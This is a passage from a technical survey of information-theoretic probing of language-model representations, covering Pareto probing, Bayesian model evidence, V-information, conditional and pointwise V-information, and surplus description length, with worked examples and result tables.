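A codelength combines accuracy and complexity so that one bit saved on the labels offsets one extra bit used to describe the probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) propose reporting accuracy and complexity separately. They argue that neither is a sensible goal alone. The most accurate probe measures how much the sentence reveals about the labels, whatever the representation. The simplest probe favours a one-hot vector, which has one position for each word in the vocabulary and only identifies the word. This is because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which is often enough for tagging.

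Their method trains many probes of different complexity on each representation and plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under this curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the representation in one number.

Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity in several ways. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads from the representation, and its nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which also reflects the size of the weights. For neural probes, they shuffled the labels among all the words in the training set, trained the same kind of probe on them, and recorded its accuracy on those same labels. This accuracy measures how much the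 probe can memorise. Unlike a control task, shuffling gives two occurrences of a word unrelated labels, so what the probe learns doesn't help it label new text.

They compared BERT with fastText, which builds a word's vector from its character sequences without using the surrounding sentence. For each language, task and representation, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 neural ones. The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech tagging, with BERT first. Values are comparable only within a row.

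| Complexity measure | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Rank | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| Memorisation | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

The same representation is best by all three measures only in English and Turkish. In Marathi, BERT leads by 0.04 when complexity is measured by rank but trails by 0.07 when it is measured by capacity to memorise.

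Pimentel and colleagues think the problem lies more in the task than in the method, because tagging single words is so easy that it hides what BERT adds. They therefore tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the grammatical head of every word in a sentence. With memorisation as the measure of complexity, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi fastText scored 0.27 and BERT 0.25.

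With the curve, a researcher doesn't have to choose a single probe or a fixed trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and can see at which levels of complexity a representation does well. For English tagging with the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors were best for the simplest probes, and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was best for more complex ones. To say which makes tags easier to extract, a reader still has to decide how simple a probe should be. The hypervolume gives a single score, but the researcher must first choose a complexity measure and, for the nuclear norm, an upper limit. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting it without the curves.

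### Bayesian evidence

Immer and colleagues return to a single score but let each representation have the probe that suits it best. They describe probing as measuring inductive bias, by which they mean how far a representation and a probe together favour the right rule for a task before seeing its labels. Their measure is the Bayesian model evidence. For a fixed representation and a probe with weights θ, it is

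p(y | x, P) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

where P specifies the probe's architecture and the prior over its weights. The integral is the average probability of the observed labels over all the weights the probe could have, weighted by the prior. A representation's score is the highest log evidence that any P in a chosen set gives it.

Evidence penalises flexibility because the probabilities of all possible label sequences must add up to 1. Suppose ten labels come from two classes and the representations are useless. One probe always gives each class a probability of 0.5, so any sequence takes 10 bits. A second probe can learn any fixed probability for the first class, and its prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If all ten labels are the same, the second probe's evidence is 1/11, or 3.5 bits. If the labels split five and five, its evidence is 1/2,772, or 11.4 bits. Its best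 setting for an even split is also 0.5, so the extra 1.4 bits arise entirely because its prior also covers settings that fit other splits better.

The negative logarithm of the evidence is the length of a Bayesian code. Blier and Ollivier note that a variational code with the same prior is never shorter than this Bayesian code, and matches its length only if β is the exact posterior, the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the labels. The length of this Bayesian code is also the prequential codelength of an ideal Bayesian probe that updates after every label, so a representation from which such a probe learns quickly has high evidence.

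For a neural probe, nobody can calculate the integral exactly. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the best weights θ* and treats the posterior as a bell curve around them:

log p(y | x, P) ≈ log p(y | x, θ*) + log p(θ* | P) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log |H|

Here k is the number of weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ*. If H is large, small changes to the weights make the fit much worse, so few settings fit well and the evidence falls. The full matrix is too large for most networks, so it is approximated with smaller blocks. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, unlike the variational codelength, which is always an upper bound on the Bayesian codelength.

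They tested the method on 28 tasks. In six languages, probes predicted part of speech, grammatical features such as tense, number and case, and the type of grammatical relation between two words. Four more tasks, all in English, concerned whole sentences or passages. The set P contained linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. Each probe had an adjustable weight decay, a penalty on large weights that sets the width of the prior.

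BERT had higher evidence than fastText for grammatical relations in every language and for case in every language except Turkish. FastText did better on tense, and on all the single-word tasks in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText did well in Turkish because the language builds words from suffixes, which fastText's character sequences can capture. The best probe for the single-word and relation tasks usually had a hidden layer. For two of the passage-level tasks, the best probe was always linear, but its evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, so it may have learned only to predict the most common answer.

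Immer and colleagues found that random representations never beat trained ones. They present this as a solution to the problem of untrained networks scoring well, but they did not test an untrained network. They tested one representation that drew a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, and another that used a fixed random vector for each word. The first was an easier test than an untrained network because it contained no information, so ordinary held-out accuracy would have exposed it too.

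### How far the scores depend on the prior

The description length of a function depends on the code used to measure it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes this explicit by defining it as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces the function under a given two-part code. Pimentel and colleagues object to description length in probing because of this dependence, since a researcher could "hack" the prior to favour whichever probes he or she likes.

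The prior's width can change the codelength substantially. The weight in the earlier example, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, took 2.8 bits under a prior of width 1. It would take 5.9 bits under a prior of width 10, and 18 bits under one of width 0.1. If all 40,000 weights in the pruned layer-1 probe were like this one, widening the prior from 1 to 10 would add about 125 kbits, which is more than the probe's codelength of 85 kbits. Retraining under the new prior would remove some of that increase.

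Grünwald and Roos accept that the choice is often partly subjective, but they defend it as practical. They say the function that acts as a prior determines the kinds of data on which a method will do well from a small sample, and need not express a belief about what is true. For regular models, its effect stays roughly constant as the labels accumulate, so it matters less per label. This is less reassuring for a probe with tens of thousands of weights, because the constant grows with the number of weights.

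Voita and Titov's variational and prequential codes gave similar lengths for tagging, at 85 and 96 kbits for real tags on layer 1. This is their best defence of the variational code, because the agreement would be surprising if the variational prior determined the result. The prequential code has no explicit prior, although its starting weights and training method play a similar role.

Immer and colleagues reply that their approach, unlike Pareto probing, does not depend on a complexity metric. This is true of the prior's width, which they fit to the labels separately for each group of weights. It is less convincing as a general claim, because a researcher still has to choose the set of architectures and the shape of the prior. Their score also leaves out the bits needed to specify which P was selected. This hardly matters for three architectures, where specifying one would take 1.6 bits.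 But in one additional analysis they fitted a separate weight decay for every weight of a linear probe, and describing thousands of such values would take many more bits.

Pimentel and colleagues instead measured memorisation, which needs no prior over weights. Their hypervolumes show that this replaces the choice of prior with a choice of complexity measure, and they acknowledge that this choice affects what a researcher will find.

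The scale of the representations can also bias a comparison. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's but otherwise identical, its probe needs weights only a tenth as large. This divides the nuclear norm by ten and changes the KL term under a prior of fixed width, though the concept is no easier to extract. Rank is unaffected, which may be part of the reason it gives a different comparison of BERT and fastText than the nuclear norm does. One of the two priors that Louizos and colleagues offer avoids the problem because its penalty depends on each scale variable's noise relative to its mean, but this prior is not a true probability distribution, so the codelength is defined only up to a constant. With other priors, researchers can rescale every representation to the same variance before probing. Repeating the calculation under a second prior would show whether a gap between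 two layers persists.

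## V-information: information that a limited observer can use

V-information limits the probe in advance, whereas variational codes and Bayesian evidence allow a complex probe but penalize its complexity. The researcher chooses a set V of predictors, such as all linear ones, and measures how much better the best of them predicts the labels with the representation than without it.

### Why an unlimited probe cannot measure ease

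The best case for limiting the probe grew out of an argument against doing so. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between labels and representations. A probe's expected loss on new labels is

loss = H(Y|X) + average KL divergence of the probe's predictions from the true label probabilities

The divergence is never negative, so the loss is never less than H(Y|X), and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. This view implies that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, and that there is no difference between a representation that encodes a concept and a probe that has learned the task.

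*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a related result by Zhu and Rudzicz, who write the loss as the entropy of the labels, minus the mutual information, plus the probe's error. A researcher sees only the total, so if one representation gives a lower loss than another, it may contain more information, or the probe may fit it better.

The argument then applies the data processing inequality. For any function f,

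I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

which means that computing on data cannot add information about Y. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about a word's tag than the sentence does. They also contain no less, provided that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words or contexts, because it is then possible in principle to work back from a vector to its sentence. The paper considers this assumption mild, though it ignores the limited precision of stored numbers.

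We can therefore conclude without an experiment that the two amounts of information are equal. The same reasoning applies to any contextual layer, and to an untrained network if its vectors are also unique. An unlimited probe would give the same result for all of them, so it could not show that training had made anything easier to extract.

Real probes behaved differently in the paper's own experiments, which compared BERT with fastText vectors on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. BERT did better in only five of them, although in theory it cannot do worse, because fastText vectors depend only on the word and BERT's vector also identifies the word. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty per tag remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, even though each figure came from the best of 50 deep probes. The paper attributes such results, which the theory rules out, to finite training data,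 from which a probe may not learn to recover the word's identity.

The paper concludes that researchers should focus on how easily information can be extracted, instead of on probe size or amounts of information, but it leaves others to define ease of extraction. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but conclude that mutual information was never the goal of probing. They point out that a code giving every sentence its own arbitrary integer has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors, though BERT's vectors are far more useful. This reply seems right, because a network's computation can be useful even though, by the data processing inequality, it cannot add mutual information. Mutual information is therefore the wrong measure of what the computation achieves.

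### Predictive families and V-entropy

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) replaced the unlimited observer with one who can use only certain predictors. Each predictor f takes either a representation x or an empty input ∅ and outputs a probability for every label. A set V of these predictors is a predictive family if it satisfies optional ignorance, a condition under which the observer can always ignore the representation. Whenever some predictor in V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every input, including ∅.

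The V-entropy is the lowest expected loss that predictors in V can reach or approach without the representation, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest with it:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)], over f in V

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)], over f in V

The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, these become the ordinary entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information. Restricting V can only raise the two entropies. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the increase the V-entropy gap, the extra bits due to the observer's limits rather than to real uncertainty about the label.

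Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative. Suppose the labels split 90/10 and the representations are vectors that are unrelated to the labels and average to zero. A linear probe without a bias term can't give the common label a higher probability on every input, so it does best by giving both labels a probability of 0.5, which takes 1 bit per label. Predicting the label frequencies without the vectors takes only 0.47 bits, so the V-information is 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 bits. Adding a bias term fixes this, because the probe can then set its other weights to zero and output the label frequencies.

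### How computation creates V-information

Xu and colleagues' main example is a set of intercepted messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Someone with unlimited computing power and the public key could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain messages have the same mutual information with any label, such as their topic. But if V contains only ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted messages have almost no V-information about the topic. Decrypting the messages increases their V-information, which violates the data processing inequality.

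We can do the calculation exactly for a toy cipher. Let the label y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the key k be another random bit. The encrypted bit c equals y if k is 0 and the opposite of y if k is 1. An observer who has both c and k can always work out y, so c and k together have 1 bit of mutual information with y.

A linear probe cannot use any of that information. The label is 1 when (c, k) is (0, 1) or (1, 0), and no straight line separates those two points from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best linear probe gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for every input. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without any input, so the V-information is zero. Decrypting c first raises the V-information to 1 bit, because a linear probe can then read the label directly. A probe with a small hidden layer can decrypt c without this extra step.

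| Predictors in V | V-information from c and k | V-information from the decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant predictions only | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probes | 0 | 1 |
| Probes with a small hidden layer | 1 | 1 |

In probing, the language model's computation is like decryption. A linear probe can predict little from the sentence itself, but such a probe can predict much more from the vectors that the model's layers compute from it.

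V-information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. If V contains only fast computations, the primes have high V-information about the product, while the product has little about the primes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this asymmetry to compare representations, since one may be easy to predict linearly from another but not the reverse.

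Xu and colleagues tested V-information on videos of handwritten digits that move by fixed rules. Mutual information is the same for every pair of frames, so it cannot show which frames are close together. With a neural image model as V, V-information recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. For frames farther apart, the estimates became more irregular, partly because the image model overfitted.

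### R-squared as a special case

The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of a quantity's variance that a regression explains. It is a form of V-information for a particular V. Suppose the label y is a number, and every predictor in V outputs a bell curve with a variance of 1/2. The mean of the curve may be any constant when there is no input, and any linear function of x when there is. The loss in nats for a predicted mean m is

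−ln p(y) = (y − m)² + ½ ln π

Without the representation, the best m is the average of y, so the expected loss is Var(Y) + ½ ln π. With the representation, the best m is the linear regression's prediction, and the expected loss is the variance of its errors plus the same constant. The constants cancel, leaving

I_V(X → Y) = Var(Y) − Var(errors) = R² × Var(Y)

If y is rescaled to a variance of 1, this equals R². For example, if the errors have a variance of 0.36, both R² and the V-information in nats are 0.64. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses this to measure what news or other text adds to a numerical time series. It takes the R² of a regression on the series and the text together and subtracts the R² of a regression on the series alone.

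The fixed variance of 1/2 is part of the choice of V. If V also allowed other variances, the V-information in the same example would be ½ ln(1/0.36) = 0.51 nats instead of 0.64. The regression line and its errors are the same in both cases, so V-information figures in nats are comparable only if their predictor families model uncertainty in the same way.

### Estimating V-information from held-out loss

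The definitions use expected losses over the whole population, but a researcher has only a finite set of N labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error for an estimate Î_V that finds the best predictors in V on those examples and averages their losses on the same examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N(V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R_N(V), the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the log probabilities from predictors in V can match N random plus and minus signs, so it is high for a family that can fit noise. B is the largest absolute value that any of these log probabilities can have. The estimate is therefore reliable if V is not too flexible, none of its predictors gives a label a probability close to zero, and there are many labels. The complexity term usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes about four times as many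 labels.

The limit is too loose to use as a practical margin of error. With 10,000 labels, 95 per cent confidence and no probability below about 0.00005 (B = 10), the second term alone is 0.54 nats, or 0.78 bits, while a two-class concept can have at most 1 bit of V-information. An ordinary probe also has no minimum probability unless the researcher restricts its weights. The theorem is more useful as a reason to prefer simple families, whose estimates converge with fewer labels.

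In practice, researchers train the probe on one set of examples and measure its loss on another. Hewitt and colleagues explain that training approximates the search for the best predictor in V, while the held-out examples approximate the population. If a probe has a held-out loss of 0.6 bits on labels with an entropy of 1 bit, the estimated V-information is 0.4 bits. The estimate tends to be too low, because the trained probe is usually worse than the best predictor in V.

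Unlike accuracy, this calculation corrects for how often each label occurs. If the labels are split 90/10 and the representations are useless for predicting them, a probe can be 90 per cent accurate by always predicting the more common label, but the V-information is zero.

V-information and accuracy can also change at different times during training. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tuned four language models on SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For all four models, estimated V-information was at its lowest in the tenth and last round of training, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had begun to assign lower probability to the correct labels long before they began to predict wrong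 ones.

That decline was only in the estimates. The V-information itself depends on the best predictor in V, so training for too long cannot lower it. A sensible estimate uses the point in training with the lowest held-out loss. The disagreement with accuracy was also limited, since the four models ranked in the same order on both measures, with BART first, followed by BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2.

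*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which two systems have the same 1 bit of V-information for a given family, but one makes no classification errors and the other is wrong half the time. V-information describes what the best predictor in the family could do, so it doesn't measure how well a particular system uses the information it has.

### Equal V-information, different codelengths

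V limits the kind of predictor but not the number of labels used to find it. In the earlier example, the probes for representations A and B both reached a loss of 0.20 bits, but B's probe learned more slowly. Suppose 0.20 bits is the best loss that V allows for either representation. The labels are evenly split, so both representations have 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 bits of V-information, even though the codelength is 330 bits for A and 455 bits for B.

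Hewitt and colleagues state that V-information does not measure how many labels a probe needs, and they regard it as complementary to codelength. Ethayarajh and colleagues prefer V-information for measuring a dataset's difficulty because it depends only on the population the examples come from, whereas codelength depends on their order.

An estimate of V-information, unlike the definition, does depend on the number of labels. If a researcher had subtracted the held-out loss from 1 bit after training on fewer labels, A and B would have seemed to differ:

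| Training labels | Estimate for A (bits) | Estimate for B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 200 labels, B's probe hasn't finished learning, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that A contains more than twice as much linearly usable information as B. It is worth checking that the losses have stopped falling before treating a gap in estimated V-information as a difference in what V can extract.

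Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the number of labels part of the definition. Both had worked on the argument from the data processing inequality, which they now criticise for its reliance on unlimited data. Their Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(X → Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | X, d_N)

where d_N is a set of N labelled examples. Each term is the expected loss of a learner that starts with a prior over its parameters θ and updates it on those examples. The learner does not see the representation for the first term and does for the second. The table for A and B shows roughly this quantity at three values of N, if the learner without representations always needs 1 bit.

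Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a learner may start with a bad assumption or overfit. Suppose x and y are independent fair bits, but the learner initially believes that they match two-thirds of the time. Its average loss when predicting y is 1.085 bits with x and 1 bit without x, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. With unlimited data and under some technical conditions, the measure approaches V-information, and it approaches mutual information if the learner's family also includes the true distribution.

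Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, using from one example to a whole treebank (a collection of grammatically annotated sentences). The probes were ordinary neural networks with a penalty on large weights, which only approximates the Bayesian learner. In English, tagging information was easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. With few examples of grammatical relations, values for BERT and its relatives were negative because the probes overfitted these models' large vectors, while fastText's values were positive. Fixed random vectors for each word slowly approached fastText on English tagging, as expected, since both kinds of vector identify the word.

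Pimentel and Cotterell consider Bayesian mutual information better for probing than codelength, because codelength grows without limit as labels are added. This objection is weak when the aim is to compare two representations on the same labels. In the A and B example, once the losses were equal, extra labels would add equally to both codelengths, and the gap would stay at 125 bits. Bayesian mutual information gives a value for each N, so a researcher still has to choose an N or compare whole curves, which may cross.

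### Conditional probing

Researchers often judge a layer by how much better a probe performs on it than on a simpler baseline, such as the network's input embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing. When performance is measured by loss, the difference estimates I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y), where R is the layer's representation and B is the baseline.

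The subtraction can penalise a layer for losing information that the baseline already provides. Suppose a layer records only whether each word has an unusual part of speech in its context, and not which word it is. Most words have their usual tag, so a probe on this layer alone would do worse than one on the embeddings, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

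Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline and the representation joined into a single long vector. The other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo and RoBERTa with linear probes, using the input embeddings as the baseline. The table gives the results in bits for ELMo's two contextual layers.

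| Concept | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For detailed tags, layer 1's lead falls from 0.04 bits to 0.01, so most of its apparent advantage came from preserving information already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the part not available from the embeddings persists much deeper. Conditioning also reduced the differences between RoBERTa's layers for grammatical relations, but it did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

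The sentiment row gives a rough idea of the estimation error. A probe that sees both vectors can ignore the baseline, so true conditional V-information cannot be lower than the baselined difference. For layer 1, however, the table gives 0.17 bits of conditional V-information and a baselined difference of 0.18 bits, which suggests that gaps of about 0.01 bits mean little.

Conditional probing is better for finding where a network adds information from context. Baselined probing comes closer to measuring how easily a concept can be read from one layer alone, because the probe gets no help from the embeddings.

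Conditional probing also depends on V. If the baseline in the cipher example is the encrypted bit and the representation is the key, neither is useful alone, but together they determine the label. A probe with a hidden layer would measure 1 bit of conditional information, while a linear probe would measure none. Hewitt and colleagues' linear probes would likewise miss any information in a layer that is useful only through an interaction with the word's identity.

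The baseline need not be a layer of the model. Garg describes his floor for probing scores as playing the same role, but the research question determines what it is. Hewitt and colleagues also suggest combining conditional probing with codelength, since both probes can be given the baseline however they are scored.

### Scoring single examples

V-information is an average over a population, which may include both very easy and very hard examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues defined pointwise V-information (PVI) to score each example:

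PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The best predictor in V that sees the input x is g′, and the best that doesn't is g. The pointwise V-information (PVI) is the number of bits that seeing x saves when encoding the label y, and its average over the population is the V-information. With three equally common labels, g gives each a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.05, the PVI is −2.74 bits, which is negative because g gave the correct label a higher probability without seeing x.

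To estimate PVI, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty inputs with the same labels, and compared the probabilities the two copies gave the correct labels of held-out examples. They fine-tuned whole networks rather than training probes on frozen representations. BERT's average PVI was 3.03 bits higher for the SNLI examples it classified correctly than for those it got wrong. For CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the difference was 2.45 bits.

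Low scores can reveal mistakes in the data. The ten CoLA test sentences with the lowest PVI included several that Ethayarajh and colleagues judged to be mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset labels as ungrammatical. But the scores are less reliable for datasets with little usable information. Correlations between different models' scores were above 0.80 on SNLI and only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA.

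They also measured which parts of the input were useful by changing the text and fine-tuning again. The table gives BERT's average PVI on SNLI in bits. The averages for single classes are not V-information, because the models were trained on all three classes together.

| Input | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
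| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| First sentence only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Words that appear in both | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |

In SNLI, word order contributed little, and the hypothesis alone provided about half the usable information, although the task is supposed to depend on the relation between the two sentences. A high score on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about that relation. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, the full posts contained 0.724 bits of usable information, and 50 potentially offensive words alone accounted for 0.490 bits. Conditioning on the sentiment of each post reduced the words' contribution only to 0.482 bits, so they provided information beyond negative sentiment.

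More recently, in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied V-information to over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, to find out whether sellers' descriptions had changed in ways that affect AI shopping agents. GPT-5-mini provided the agent's decision about each listing. For the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the decisions from the text and another to predict them without it.

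Average PVI was 0.143 bits higher in the later period, over 40 per cent of the largest possible increase. The rise held across prompts and models, and did not occur in regulated text that Frey and Ethayarajh used as a control. A separate study with people found little or no change in the information that humans could use.

The higher score means the listings made the agent's decisions more predictable, not that the agent chose them more often. The data are also observational, so the result does not show that sellers were deliberately writing for AI systems. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large language model is not guaranteed to find the best predictor. They also trained separate models for each period, so a difference in how well the models trained could look like a change in the listings.

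### How the choice of V decides the answer

Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a concept. Choosing linear probes tests whether the concept is linearly readable, and researchers should have a reason for choosing them that is independent of the results. For example, Hewitt and Christopher Manning had earlier proposed that distances between words in a grammatical tree match squared distances between their vectors after a linear transformation. The corresponding V contains only probes of that form, so a good score supports that specific claim about the geometry of the representation.

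This approach works less well for ranking representations by how easily a concept can be extracted. V specifies which predictors the observer may use, but doesn't distinguish easy ones from hard ones. In the cipher example, decryption adds 1 bit of usable information for an observer with linear probes and none for one with a small hidden layer, and neither figure is more correct. A linear rule that a probe could learn from 100 labels also counts the same as one that takes 100,000.

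Researchers who want to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a representation often train it so that a particular family of classifiers cannot predict the attribute. This amounts to minimising V-information for that family. Xu and colleagues found that, on three standard datasets, these representations usually protected the attribute from the family used in training, but other neural networks could extract more information about it. Low V-information therefore shows only that the chosen family cannot use the information, which may still be in the representation.

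Codelength also requires choosing a probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. But Voita and Titov's codelengths for real tags barely changed across ten probe sizes, and V-information does not have similar stability in general. The simplest precaution is to report V-information for several probe families, from linear probes to networks with one or two hidden layers. If the same representation has the most V-information with every family, its top rank does not depend on which of those families is used.

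The definition of V also causes a problem when researchers fine-tune whole networks. BERT's family contains every function that its architecture can compute with any setting of the weights, so a randomly initialised copy has the same family. Both therefore have the same V-information about any label, even though the pretrained network would almost certainly learn the task from fewer examples. Any difference in their estimates would come from how well training searched the family with the available labels, so estimates for fine-tuned networks partly measure ease of learning, which the definition leaves out.

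## Fixing the target loss: surplus description length and sample complexity

Unlike V-information, codelength reflects how many labels a probe needs, but it also depends on how many labels the researcher has. An alternative is to set a target loss in advance and measure what it takes to train a probe that reaches it. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed two such measures. Surplus description length (SDL) is in bits, and sample complexity is a number of labels.

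### Several measures on one curve

Whitney and colleagues compare measures by locating each one on the loss-data curve, their name for the learning curve. L(n) is the probe's held-out loss after training on n labels. It is an average over many random draws of n labels, so it doesn't depend on their order. ε is the target loss.

| Measure | Where it appears on the curve | What the researcher fixes |
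|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Height of the curve at n labels | n |
| Mutual information | Height the curve approaches with unlimited labels | Unlimited n |
| Codelength | Area under the curve from 0 to n | n |
| Sample complexity | Number of labels at which the curve falls to ε | ε |
| SDL | Area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε | ε |

The mutual information entry assumes an unrestricted probe, whose curve approaches H(Y|X). If the probe comes from a restricted family V, the lowest limit the curve can approach is the conditional V-entropy.

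Whitney and colleagues object that validation loss and codelength always rank the representations, even when there are too few labels to train a useful probe on any of them. With more labels, the ranking may reverse.

### The parity example

The theoretical example uses inputs of d random bits. A hidden rule selects some positions, and the label is 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The two representations are the raw input and a single bit that copies the label but is wrong with probability α.

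With the noisy copy, a probe can be right with probability 1 − α from the start, but it can never do better. With the raw input, each labelled example gives one linear equation about which positions the rule uses. Once there are d independent equations, a learner that can solve them recovers the rule exactly and makes no more mistakes.

Suppose d is 100 and α is 0.1. The noisy copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. An ideal learner with the raw input needs one bit for each label whose equation doesn't follow from earlier ones. At most 100 labels can meet that condition, so its codelength stops growing at 100 bits.

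| Labels | Noisy copy: loss | Noisy copy: codelength | Raw input: loss | Raw input: codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 23 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.47 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 469 | 0 | 100 |

Both measures rank the noisy copy higher at 50 labels and the raw input higher at 1,000. Their rankings differ at 150, because codelength still includes the bits used before the learner found the rule. The codelengths cross at about 213 labels.

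The example depends on a learner that solves equations. As in the cipher example, a linear probe cannot learn the parity of two or more bits, and neural networks trained in the usual way have great difficulty learning long parities. With ordinary probes, the noisy copy might therefore keep scoring better at any practical dataset size.

### Definitions

SDL adds up the loss above the target, and sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which the probe reaches it:

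SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

SC(ε) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Surplus description length (SDL) is the number of extra bits Alice sends because she and Bob have to train a probe instead of starting with a predictor whose loss is ε. Once the probe's loss falls below ε and stays there, further labels add nothing to SDL, but they keep adding to the codelength as long as any uncertainty remains.

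With a target of 0.25 bits, representation A from the earlier example has a loss 0.75 bits above the target on each of the first 100 labels, 0.25 above on each of the next 100 and 0.05 above on each of the next 200, so its SDL is 75 + 25 + 10 = 110 bits. Representation B's SDL is 75 + 70 + 90 = 235 bits. The difference of 125 bits is the same as the difference between their codelengths, because the two probes have equal losses after the first 400 labels.

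Sample complexity does not separate A from B at this target. Both probes have a loss above 0.25 bits after training on 200 labels and below it after 400, so both sample complexities lie between 200 and 400. Training probes at sizes in between would narrow the range. But sample complexity would still not measure how far each probe's loss was above the target before reaching it, which is what makes B's SDL so much larger.

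Sample complexity is easier to interpret than surplus description length, and it works with measures other than log loss. For example, a researcher could ask how many labels a probe needs to reach 95 per cent accuracy.

SDL is guaranteed to be finite only if the target is strictly above the loss that the probe approaches. Whitney and colleagues first define SDL with H(Y|X) as the target and describe it as bounded, but that isn't true in general. For the well-behaved statistical models mentioned earlier, the bits needed to learn k parameters grow as (k/2) log₂ n, so the total loss in excess of the entropy grows without limit even though the loss approaches the entropy.

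### Reversals with images

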